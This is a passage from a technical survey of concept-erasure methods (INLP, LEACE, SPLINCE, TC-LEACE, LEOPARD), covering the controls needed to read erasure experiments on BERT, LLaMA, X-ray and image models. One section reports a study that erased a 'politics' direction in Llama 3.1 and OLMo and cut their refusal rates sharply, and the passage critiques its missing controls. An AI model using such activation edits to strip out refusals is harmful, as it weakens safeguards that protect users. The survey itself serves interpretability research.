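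Probe accuracy did not predict how much damage erasing a property did. For example, probes read phrase starts more accurately than dependency labels, yet erasing phrase starts did no damage. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage had a magnitude of about 0.09, with a p-value of 0.87. With only six data points, a correlation would have to be nearly perfect to reach significance, so the phrase-start result is better evidence than the correlation.

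Results for individual words give more reason to think that part of speech matters. In the hidden-word version, erasing coarse part of speech cut BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, while accuracy was 84% after random deletion. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%, and random deletion alone lowered it by about half as much. After the erasure, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". It predicted a noun or verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the erasure.

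A model that could no longer distinguish parts of speech would probably make these mistakes, but so would a model that picked words almost at random from its vocabulary, since most of those words are nouns, verbs and the like. The result for determiners is more convincing, because the random control had no effect there.

### How the result changes with the eraser

*LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech test one layer at a time, using INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, and LEACE, which removed 17. The two methods gave different results for where in the network part of speech matters. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE changed accuracy only slightly until layer 8 and reduced it most at layer 11. *LEACE* attributes the difference to collateral damage, arguing that an effect can't be assigned to one concept when the edit removes hundreds of dimensions.

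The control in this experiment deleted 18 random dimensions, which is the right number for LEACE but far too few for INLP. No test restored the label. Elazar and colleagues had also used INLP to erase coarse part of speech from each layer, but they subtracted the effect of deleting as many random directions. Their largest effect was 41 points, at layer 11. The peak at layer 6 in this experiment may therefore be partly due to the effect of deleting any 360 dimensions there, although the two INLP experiments also used different tags and numbers of rounds.

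In both studies, erasure had its largest effect in later layers than those where probes identified part of speech best. In 2026, Jiang found a similar mismatch in every pretrained model tested. The probe was most accurate at one layer, but deleting its direction did the most damage at another.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) is the most direct comparison of erasers. It repeated the copying task for three of the six properties with INLP, mean projection and LEACE, and ran both controls for each. The table shows the percentage of words BERT got right, with the result of random deletion in brackets.

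| Eraser | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP, original study | 7.1 (12.3) | 12.3 (56.5) | 61.9 (89.7) |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

The amount of reliance an experiment finds depends heavily on the erasure method. For coarse part of speech, the drop beyond random deletion was 28 points in the original study, 17 when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated it with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Dependency labels seemed to matter most in the original study, but fine part of speech seemed to matter most with mean projection and LEACE.

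BERT lost more than five times as many points after INLP as after LEACE, even though the probes suggest that INLP removed less of the concept. After INLP, a new probe identified coarse part of speech for 34% of words, slightly better than the 32% from always guessing the most common value. After LEACE, a new probe identified it for only 26%.

When the erased label was given back, accuracy was also higher after the smaller edits. With mean projection or LEACE, it returned to between 96.6% and 96.8% for all three properties. With INLP, it reached 87.1% for dependency labels and 92.2% for fine part of speech. Retraining may repair some damage by itself, but all three erasers had the same retraining and only INLP fell clearly short.

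In two of the three INLP tests, random deletion did more harm than erasure. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP fails the control, so its results can't link these properties to BERT's behaviour. But the control removed more of the activations than INLP did, so the comparison can't show whether INLP did more harm than random damage of the same size. For dependency labels, INLP deleted 779 directions, but many overlapped, and the number of independent dimensions in the activations fell by 629, from 739 to 110. Random directions hardly overlap, so deleting 779 of them wipes out an activation completely, since it has only 768 dimensions. For fine part of speech, deleting 765 random directions would leave three dimensions.

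Even so, the results for mean projection and LEACE are good evidence that BERT's predictions depend on all three properties to some extent. These edits deleted between 12 and 45 directions, and random deletions of that size reduced accuracy by less than half a point. Results for separate word classes also support this conclusion. LEACE reduced accuracy on determiners by 68 points and barely changed accuracy on nouns, whereas INLP reduced accuracy on nouns by 16 points, so the damage to nouns looks like a side effect of INLP. However, the percentages imply samples of only about 34 determiners and 117 nouns, and the published figures come from a single run on a single model.

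Barez and colleagues (2026) list one of the method's assumptions as the ability of an eraser to remove a property without changing anything else. A smaller edit comes closer to this ideal, but the smallest measured effect is not necessarily the true one. Collateral damage makes the measured effect too large, while information that the eraser leaves behind in nonlinear form can make it too small. LEACE reduces collateral damage but does not address the remaining nonlinear information.

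### Erasing part of speech at every layer

In all these experiments, the researchers edited one layer at a time. Concept scrubbing instead erases a concept at every layer. *LEACE* used it to erase part of speech in LLaMA and Pythia, two families of models that predict the next token in a text. The paper measured performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The last column gives the score of a predictor that ignores context and uses only how common each token is.

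| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

For LLaMA 7B, a score of 0.69 means that the model typically gave each byte a probability of about 62%. This fell to about 30% after LEACE and about 11% after SAL. Random erasure had almost no effect. *LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on part of speech, and adds that using SAL alone would have led to overestimating that reliance.

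SAL removes as many dimensions as LEACE here, but it changes the rest of the activation more. Two erasure methods can therefore remove the same concept and pass the same random control, yet have effects that differ by more than a factor of two.

The argument against SAL also applies to LEACE. After LEACE, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies would. Losing part-of-speech information can't fully explain this, because token frequencies require no knowledge of the context's grammar. A network that had lost only that information, and could still use everything else well, should do at least as well as the table. So at least some of the damage must come from later layers mishandling the edited activations. Two other Pythia models also did worse than the table after LEACE, while all three LLaMA models did better.

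The random control doesn't rule this out, because activations may barely vary along random directions. No experiment gave the part-of-speech labels back to the scrubbed models, so it is unclear how much of the loss the labels could repair.

### Political refusals

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), Yadav, Ortu and colleagues used erasure to test whether chatbots refuse politically sensitive requests because the requests are harmful or because they are political. They reasoned that if a model refused less often after they erased the concept of politics from its activations, its refusals had depended on the political content.

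The researchers assembled 3,600 sensitive prompts, half based on tweets that governments or the platform had removed and half on topics that are sensitive in China, adapted to several countries. To fit LEACE, they contrasted 150 of these prompts with 150 prompts about taboo subjects that were meant to be harmful but not political. After erasure, the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.1% to 14.9%, and that of OLMo 7B fell from 21.0% to 9.4%. They conclude that Llama is highly sensitive to political context.

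The researchers checked that the concept was gone by probing for it. The probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 35% for Llama and 46% for OLMo, where guessing would score 50%. These models' activations have 4,096 dimensions, and with that many, a linear probe can usually separate 300 points whatever their labels. Unless the researchers tested the probe on new prompts, the initial 100% doesn't show that the models represent politics as a distinct concept.

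The study reports neither a random erasure nor a test that restored the label. It also does not show whether the edited models still worked. The refusal rate excludes irrelevant or nonsensical answers, and the study does not report how many there were after erasure. That number matters because the same edit made LlamaGuard 3, a model that screens prompts for safety, fail on every prompt. If the edit also garbled many of Llama's answers, the refusal rate would cover only the rest.

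Erasing one random direction as a control would probably not have settled the question, since doing so rarely affects a large model. A more informative control would be to erase another difference between two sets of harmful prompts, such as those about drugs and those about weapons. If refusals fell just as much, politics would not explain the drop.

### Controls in experiments from 2026

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) examines whether language models use an internal representation of which event causes which. The researchers swapped cause and effect in a prompt and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Deleting a direction associated with commonsense causes removed 96% of the change. As controls, the researchers deleted a direction obtained in the same way from nonsense prompts, and a random direction. Neither deletion had a comparable effect.

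Erasing the causal label with LEACE didn't reproduce the effect either. The controls therefore show that the effect is specific to the deleted direction, but not that it comes from removing the labelled concept. If the researchers had used only LEACE, they might have concluded that the model ignores causal direction.

Some experiments now set standards that a control must meet. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) studies models that simulate users with an assigned trait, and erases a four-dimensional subspace to stop the trait from affecting answers to unrelated questions. The erasure must remove more than half of this unwanted influence, while the median effect of erasing 20 random subspaces of the same size must stay below 10%. One model, Gemma-4, failed the random check, and the researchers left it out of the results they interpret. With a single random subspace, they might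 not have noticed the problem.

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) addresses the weakness of random directions as controls by matching their "energy" to that of the erased direction, so that both edits remove a similar amount of the activation. Billa used LEACE to erase negation, sentiment and entailment from BERT. At layer 11, erasing negation reduced the distance between the activations of closely matched sentences by about 10%, while the random control changed it by 0.1%. These distances may or may not affect what BERT does.

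Billa therefore also tested the edited model on several tasks, and 8 of 11 checks gave the result expected if each erasure affected only its own concept. In one of the failures, BERT could still fill in "not" and "never" after negation was erased. Billa attributes this to the task being too easy, since the unedited model scored 96%. But that score could still have fallen a lot, so it seems more likely that BERT did not need the erased direction for this task. Billa doesn't report giving the labels back.

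Other work also describes directions as necessary, but on the basis of a different measurement. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) erased the direction that distinguishes a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, then measured how well a probe could still tell them apart (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, R-LACE reduced the score from 0.94 to 0.48, while 32 rounds of INLP left it at 0.73. The paper concludes that the direction is necessary for detecting correctness. These scores measure how completely each method removed the concept, not whether the model had been using it.

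### When erasure changes nothing

Negative results also need a control, in which the researchers know that the model must use the erased information. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, built one from a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The second sentence is the same as the first except for one noun phrase. For example, "all dogs bark" implies "all poodles bark", but "some dogs bark" does not imply "some poodles bark". By design, the answer depends on only two features: how the meanings of the two phrases are related, and which kind of replacement the rest of the sentence permits.

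The researchers used INLP to erase these features from the last activation before the model's classifier. One version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, had an accuracy of 79.8%. Erasing either feature changed this by no more than 0.1 points, and erasing both raised it by 0.3. They then erased the correct answer. A probe's accuracy at reading the answer fell from 78% to 41%, but the model's own accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. In another version of RoBERTa, erasing the answer lowered the model's accuracy by 16.5 points.

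The reasoning of amnesic probing implies that the first model doesn't use the answer to produce its output. Rozanova and colleagues conclude that an unchanged score is not evidence that the erased information is irrelevant. They suggest that INLP removed too few dimensions from an activation that stores the same information many times.

They say the classifier is linear, but a linear classifier that still gets 78% of answers right is itself a linear probe that can read the answer. Either INLP had not removed the answer from these examples, or the classifier is not linear. The second is plausible because RoBERTa's standard classifier includes a nonlinear layer.

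Deleting a few random directions also had no effect, so the random control did not reveal a problem. The researchers therefore tried the reverse, which they call mnestic probing. They kept only the directions that INLP finds and deleted all the others. Accuracy rose steeply when they kept just a few directions for the answer, or for the two features combined. Keeping random directions gave erratic results. Sometimes three matched the full activation and sometimes they were nearly useless, so a comparison with a single random set could have made the same features look either essential or irrelevant.

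## When the erased concept is correlated with others

INLP damaged BERT partly because it deleted hundreds of directions. But deleting a single direction can also mislead if the target concept is correlated with something the model does use.

In chest X-rays, for example, chest tubes are correlated with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), because doctors often treat the condition by inserting a tube into the chest. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Of the 1,423 images with a chest tube, 1,253 (88%) also showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the images without a tube.

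Suppose a model's activation is (W, Z), where W is 1 if the image shows a pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, and Z is 1 if the image shows a tube and 0 otherwise. The model predicts a pneumothorax when the first entry exceeds 0.5, and does not use the second. Its predictions are always correct.

Erasing the tube with LEACE also changes the first entry, W. The average activation is (0.88, 1) for images with a tube and (0.11, 0) for the rest, a difference of (0.77, 1). LEACE makes the averages equal by subtracting a multiple of this difference from each activation. The first entry becomes W − 0.77(Z − 0.07), where 0.07 is the share of all images with a tube. For a patient with both a pneumothorax and a tube, this entry falls from 1 to 0.29, so the model misses all 1,253 of these patients, or 39% of all pneumothoraces.

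The usual controls would not reveal the mistake of concluding that the model relied on chest tubes. In a realistic activation with hundreds of dimensions, deleting one random direction would have almost no effect. Giving the tube label back would repair the damage completely, because a retrained layer could use it to add 0.77(Z − 0.07) back to the first entry.

### Why probes use correlated features

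LEACE changes the first entry in this example because the averages differ there. Methods that find directions by training probes have a further problem, which is that a probe may use features of another concept even when this doesn't make it more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*.

The proof assumes conditions that favour the probe. The activation divides into separate concept features and task features, and the concept features alone are enough to classify every example correctly. The probe maximises its margin, which is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest examples. (Logistic regression approaches the same solution on such data if training continues long enough.) Even so, the maximum-margin probe gives the task features some weight if they can also separate, by concept, the examples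 nearest the boundary of a probe that uses only the concept features.

For example, suppose the first entry of an activation is a task feature and the second is a concept feature. The activations (1, 1) and (−1, 3) have the concept, while (−1, −1) and (1, −3) do not. A probe that uses only the second entry has a margin of 1. Weighting both entries equally raises the margin to about 1.41, so the trained probe uses equal weights, and INLP deletes the direction (1, 1). Both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) then become (0, 0), and a model that reads only the task feature can no longer distinguish them.

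The task feature and the concept are not correlated across these four activations. LEACE, which works from averages, would leave the task feature unchanged. The damage here comes from how the probe chooses its direction, whereas in the chest-tube example it comes from the correlation.

Kumar and colleagues' main theorem applies this result to INLP. If the probe uses both concept and task features, the first round mixes them. If it uses only task features, the first round damages those and leaves the concept untouched. Later rounds cannot undo the damage, and enough of them can destroy all the information in the activation.

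To test this, they trained classifiers on data in which the concept had only one value, so that the classifiers would not learn to use it. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". They then froze each classifier and used INLP to erase the concept, fitting INLP to data in which task and concept were associated to different degrees. A selective eraser should leave such a classifier's accuracy unchanged, but at every level of association except zero, accuracy fell to chance on the contradiction task and below 60% on two tasks using tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race.

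On a synthetic task, accuracy eventually fell to chance even without an association, but it fell faster when the association was stronger. Each round of erasure deletes one direction however strong the association is, so the number of directions deleted can't explain the difference in speed.

Stopping INLP early can leave a classifier more dependent on the concept than it was before. In one synthetic test, accuracy began to drop in the seventh round. By then, changing the concept in the text altered the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger change than before the erasure. The erasure had mixed the concept into features that the classifier used. The same happens in the chest-tube example, where the first entry depends on the tube only after LEACE is used to erase it.

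### Erasing a concept overall or within each class

He and colleagues consider hospitals that share activations instead of the X-rays themselves. The recipients should be able to detect a pneumothorax without learning about a patient's past treatment. There are two ways they could infer that a patient had a tube:

- Imputation uses the association between the diagnosis and the tube. Anyone who knows that a patient has a pneumothorax can guess that a tube is more likely, even without seeing the activation.
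- Conditional leakage is what the activation reveals about the tube beyond what the diagnosis reveals. It occurs when the activation helps to tell who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

Ordinary linear guardedness, which He and colleagues call global, requires the average activation to be the same for patients with and without a tube. Task-conditional linear guardedness requires this separately among patients with a pneumothorax and among those without one. He and colleagues prove that if the diagnosis and the tube are associated, no edit can meet both requirements and still keep a linear signal of the diagnosis. A linear signal here is a weighted sum of the activation's entries whose average depends on the diagnosis.

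The proof is short. Suppose task-conditional guardedness holds, and take any weighted sum. Let its average be g₁ for patients with a pneumothorax and g₀ for the others. Within each diagnosis, the average is the same with and without a tube, so the averages by tube status depend only on how common the diagnosis is in each group:

average with a tube = g₀ + 0.88(g₁ − g₀)

average without a tube = g₀ + 0.11(g₁ − g₀)

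The difference is 0.77(g₁ − g₀). Global guardedness requires it to be zero, so g₁ must equal g₀, and the weighted sum carries no signal of the diagnosis.

Any eraser that removes the concept overall, however powerful, must therefore either destroy the linear signal or make it depend on the tube. He and colleagues prove a similar result for edits that make the activation completely independent of the tube. This result also covers nonlinear signals.

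### What SPLINCE and task-conditional LEACE preserve

The covariance between the activation and the tube has a part within each diagnosis and a part that comes from the diagnosis itself:

Cov(h, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

In this formula, q is the share of images with a pneumothorax, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark images with and without one. In each group, c is the covariance between the activation and the presence of a tube, ρ is the share of images with a tube, and μ is the average activation. LEACE deletes the direction of the whole sum. Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which He and colleagues introduce, deletes only the directions c₀ and c₁. Because it leaves the last term, it allows imputation and does not ensure global guardedness. Fitting TC-LEACE requires both labels, but it can then be applied to new activations without either.

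*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which keeps global guardedness. SPLINCE makes the smallest affine edit that removes all covariance between the activations and the concept while leaving their covariance with a chosen task label unchanged. When the concept and task label are both binary, this is possible unless the two covariances lie along the same direction.

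The table shows what each method does to the first entry in the chest-tube example, which the model compares with 0.5.

| Pneumothorax | Tube | Images | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,253 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1,943 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.43 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 170 | 0 | −0.71 | −1.08 | 0 |
| No | No | 15,871 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 |

TC-LEACE leaves the model's answers unchanged. It replaces the second entry with the share of images with the same diagnosis that have a tube, either 0.39 or 0.01, so the entry carries no information beyond the diagnosis. SPLINCE restores the covariance with the diagnosis by stretching LEACE's values, so the model still misses the same 1,253 patients. Among patients with a pneumothorax, the first entry still distinguishes those who had a tube from those who didn't, as the theorem implies.

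SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same directions and differ only in the subspace they project the activations onto. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained on the edited activations, without a penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions whichever method is used. But an erasure experiment keeps the model frozen, so the choice of method can greatly affect the model's predictions.

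Researchers erased gender stereotypes about professions from the last layer of Llama models while trying to preserve factual gender, such as "waiter" versus "waitress". In the unedited Llama 3 8B, a one-unit increase in a word's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0. After erasure, the factor was 3.5 with SAL, 7.7 with LEACE and 13.4 with SPLINCE, although all three methods reduced the effect of stereotypes by similar amounts. A researcher who used SAL might therefore conclude that factual gender depends much more heavily on stereotypes than a researcher who used SPLINCE would.

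Preserving covariance doesn't always preserve behaviour. In Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE raised the factual factor from 15.7 to 24.3. Holstege and colleagues also warn that SPLINCE can distort activations, because it prioritises preserving covariance over keeping the edit small, and that it sometimes fails in middle layers.

### Results on X-rays and faces

He and colleagues tested LEACE and TC-LEACE on the New Zealand X-rays, using activations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1.

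| Classifier's task | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a pneumothorax | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detect a pneumothorax, images without tubes only | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

The linear classifiers were trained after each edit, so the results show how much linear information was lost, not how a frozen model would behave. LEACE probably affected the diagnosis partly by removing a real shortcut, since the unedited classifier's scores suggest that it used tubes as a clue. But performance also fell on images without tubes, where a tube can't help to distinguish patients, so LEACE must have removed other information about the diagnosis too. It also made treated pneumothoraces harder to detect than untreated ones, reversing the original order, as in the (W, Z) example.

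TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss in detecting a pneumothorax. In theory, it should also have reduced the last row to 0.5, but this is guaranteed only on the data used to fit it, which included only about 100 patients with a tube and no pneumothorax. When the researchers fitted and tested the erasers on the same activations, linear classifiers scored 0.50 and 0.48 within the two diagnoses after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.56 and 0.53 after LEACE. Nonlinear classifiers could still detect tubes after either edit.

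A second experiment used four image models and 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of labelled photographs of celebrities. In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the concept to erase. The association between them, measured in the same way as the 0.77 above, ranged from zero to 0.68, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. Most of LEACE's damage to linear classifiers came from comparisons between faces that differed in the erased attribute. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, this part of the damage was 0.031 to 0.039, and TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of it. In the third with the weakest associations, TC-LEACE did very slightly worse than LEACE. Its advantage across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

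Researchers can also estimate this damage before erasing anything. He et al. derived a formula that predicts it from the strength of the association and the classifier's original performance. The formula explained 92% to 96% of the variation across the CelebA pairs, but it greatly overestimated the damage to nonlinear classifiers, so it may not apply to a frozen network with many layers after the edit.

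### Separating the two concepts

One remedy is to balance the data before fitting the eraser. If a pneumothorax is equally common with and without a tube, the averages in the (W, Z) example differ only in the second entry, and LEACE leaves the diagnosis intact. But in ordinary data the diagnosis would still reveal something about the tube, so balancing means losing global guardedness. It can also discard most of the data. Making all four groups the same size would leave 680 of the 19,237 X-rays, fewer than the 768 dimensions of the activations.

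A probe can learn an object's typical background even when it is trained on as many images with the object as without it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then collected images that a probe had wrongly classified as containing the object, and trained a second probe to distinguish these from other images without it. None of the second probe's training images contained the object, yet it detected the object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first. The two probes' directions were also similar, so deleting the first direction would probably remove much of the information about the typical background too.

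Erasing each concept separately and comparing the results can also help show which one the model uses. In the (W, Z) example, erasing the diagnosis makes the model useless, erasing the tube overall makes it miss 39% of pneumothoraces, and erasing the tube within each diagnosis has no effect. A model that read only the second entry would instead fail after either erasure of the tube but not after erasure of the diagnosis. The comparison is harder to interpret if the model uses both entries.

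Kumar and colleagues suggest testing the eraser on a model that can't be using the concept. For example, a researcher could train a classifier only on patients without tubes, then erase the concept of tubes from its activations. Any loss of accuracy would come from removing other information the classifier uses, and would give a baseline for the loss in the original model.

Other methods try to separate the concepts before erasing one. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) estimates directions for the task and the concept together, so that the concept's direction doesn't include part of the task's. Pont and Garth transform the activations to reduce the overlap. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background is correlated with the type of bird, accuracy on the worst-classified group was 56.5% before erasure and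 13.7% after either LEACE or SPLINCE. Transforming the activations before erasure raised it to about 74%. This can help build a better classifier, but it doesn't show whether the original model relied on the background, because the transformation changes the classifier's input.

None of these remedies works if the two concepts never vary separately in the data. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine text in which "walk" appears only as a plural verb and "go" only as a singular one. The verb then determines the number, so erasing all information about number also erases which verb it is. They propose judging an eraser as if verb and number could vary independently, but this requires combinations that the text never contains.

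A linear edit also can't separate the concepts if the model stores them along the same direction. Any edit that deletes the tube's direction deletes the diagnosis too, no matter how many X-rays the researcher has.

A more common difficulty is that nobody knows which other concepts are correlated with the target, as *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) points out. Balancing, TC-LEACE and SPLINCE all need labels for the concept they protect. MANCE doesn't need these labels because it restricts each edit to directions along which similar natural activations vary. This may not help with chest tubes, however, because tubes and diagnoses vary together in natural activations, so an edit along those directions can still change both.

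## What nonlinear readers recover after linear erasure

LEACE prevents every linear probe from recovering the concept, but the layers that receive the edited activation are nonlinear. If they can still extract the concept, the premise that it is gone is false.

### Guardedness and independence

The premise requires statistical independence. An activation h is independent of a concept Z if it has the same distribution for every value of Z. Activations for different values of Z must then match in their averages, in how widely they spread, and in which combinations of entries occur together. Linear guardedness requires only the averages to match.

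Mutual information, written I(h; Z), is the number of bits by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Suppose the later layers compute an output y from h and have no other source of information about Z. The data-processing inequality then applies:

I(y; Z) ≤ I(h; Z)

Processing activations cannot add information about a concept. If an edit made the activations independent of the concept, the output would therefore carry no information about it, whatever the later layers computed. No other reader could recover information about the concept from those activations either, including readers that no researcher has thought to train.

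Linear guardedness does not guarantee that the model can't use the concept. *LEACE* argues that the model can't use a concept if no classifier in a given family can beat a constant guess, provided that the family is "expressive enough relative to" the model. Linear probes are not expressive enough when several nonlinear layers follow the edit. The information that a linear probe can extract is only a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the concept, so the activations can still contain any amount of information about the concept when a linear probe extracts none.

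### A concept that linear probes cannot see

Suppose an activation has two independent entries, a and b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The concept is their product, Z = ab.

| a | b | Z = ab | a + b | Absolute value of a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | 2 |

The average activation is (0, 0) for both values of Z, so the activations are already linearly guarded and LEACE leaves them unchanged. Yet they determine Z completely, so their mutual information with Z is 1 bit, the maximum for a concept with two equally likely values.

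A very small network can read it. A ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units are enough to compute the last column:

|a + b| = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b)

Subtracting 1 gives Z exactly.

Even a linear output layer can act on Z if it chooses among three or more answers, because picking the highest of several linear scores is a nonlinear step. Suppose three answers have scores of a + b, 1 and −(a + b). The layer then picks the second answer exactly when Z is −1.

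This is also a limit of log-linear guardedness, the version of the definition for probes that convert linear scores into probabilities, as logistic regression does. The activations in the table satisfy this version because equal averages prevent such a probe from improving on a constant guess. But when a log-linear model chooses among three answers, its choice still reveals Z. The last step of a language model is also log-linear, with thousands of words to choose from instead of three answers.

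### How much nonlinear probes recover

Nonlinear probes can still recover much of the information about a concept from real activations after LEACE. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, trained nonlinear probes to distinguish representations of tweets in African-American English from those in Standard American English, a distinction the dataset uses as a label for race. The probes were right 88.0% of the time before LEACE and 84.5% after it, where guessing would score 50%. Gender was even easier to recover, with accuracy falling only from 99.4% to 98.6% in biographies and from 100% to 96.3% in word vectors.

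Avitan and colleagues found the same problem in 13 language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They used LEACE to erase three concepts from each model's middle layer: gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Nonlinear probes trained after the erasure were still, on average, 18.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

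They also tried removing the main difference between the groups' covariances along with the difference in averages, which reduced the probes' advantage to 8.9 points. The concept is in the covariance in the product example too, because a and b always agree when Z is +1 and always disagree when Z is −1. Much of what LEACE leaves in real models therefore seems to be this kind of second-order information, although the extra edit may also have removed directions that carried the concept in other ways.

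### How a network comes to store a product

Fel and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire tracked a concept through the layers of the image model DINOv2. They trained the model to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds, using pictures in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird was on water. Throughout training, they used LEACE to erase the background from the activations at layer 9, while all the model's weights could still change.

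At that layer, the original linear probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.44 and a newly fitted one had 0.59, both close to chance. Nonlinear probes scored above 0.98. Within two more layers, linear probes could detect the background again. LEACE had equalised the average activations for land and water, but their covariances still differed, and the next layers turned that difference into a linear signal.

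The paper calls this kind of storage a product code and explains how an ordinary layer produces one. Suppose an activation contains the concept Z and an unrelated feature a, each +1 or −1 and independent of the other. If a ReLU unit adds them, its output is 2 when both are +1 and 0 otherwise, which can be written as:

ReLU(a + Z) = ½(1 + a + Z + aZ)

The last term is a product that arises incidentally. LEACE removes the Z term, because only that term covaries with the concept, and leaves aZ in place. If we call this product b, the activation contains a and b with Z = ab, as in the table above, and the next layer can recover Z from |a + b|. The DINOv2 measurements show that the background survived in the covariances, but not that the model used this exact formula.

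A smaller experiment by Fel and colleagues shows a network relying on such a code. They trained a network with a linear eraser between two ReLU blocks, refitting the eraser at regular intervals during training. The eraser removed an unwanted feature that was useful for the task. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with this feature and 65.2% without it.

The result depended on the number of training steps between refits. With 20 or more, the network rebuilt a linear version of the feature, and a fresh erasure cut accuracy to about 50%. With 10 or fewer, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the feature's variance while a nonlinear probe explained 99%, and accuracy immediately after a fresh erasure was 80%.

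An erasure experiment on the second network would give a false negative. The linear probe fails and performance is unchanged, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the feature, which any network needs to reach 80%. The result comes from a single training run, and the constant refitting put unusual pressure on the network to find another code. It proves that such networks can exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them.

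### Erasers aimed at nonlinear readers

Kernel methods extend linear erasure by first expanding the activation with nonlinear functions of its entries. In the product example, a researcher could expand (a, b) to (a, b, ab). The concept is then the third entry, which a linear eraser sets to zero.

Setting the third entry of the expansion (a, b, ab) to zero protects only against readers that are linear in that expansion. Another reader can still recover Z by multiplying the first two entries. An erasure experiment also has to put a two-entry activation back into the model, and no such activation expands to (a, b, 0), because ab is never zero. Dropping the third entry returns the original activation.

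Saillenfest and Lemberger say that kernel versions of linear erasers do not fully remove the concept. Obliviator, a newer kernel method, is more thorough. However, Avitan and colleagues point out that its edited activations may have a different number of entries from the originals. Researchers can still probe such activations, but cannot insert them into the model as they are.

LEOPARD, the method that Saillenfest and Lemberger introduce, keeps a chosen number of directions and deletes the rest. It searches for directions along which the whole distribution of activations is the same for every value of the concept. To compare two groups, it uses a measure of similarity that is close to 1 for nearby activations and close to 0 for distant ones:

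discrepancy = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

With this similarity function, the true discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the product example, keeping the direction of a gives zero discrepancy, because a is equally likely to be +1 or −1 for either value of Z. Keeping the direction of a + b does not, because the sum is 2 or −2 for one value of Z and always 0 for the other, even though the averages match.

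LEOPARD works better if an orthogonal version of LEACE first removes the difference in averages. The table shows how well this combination erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies. The last column gives the accuracy of a new classifier trained to predict the person's occupation.

| Edit | Directions kept | Gender probe (%) | Occupation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4 | 80.0 |
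| LEACE alone | 767 | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD | 500 | 79.7 | 75.5 |
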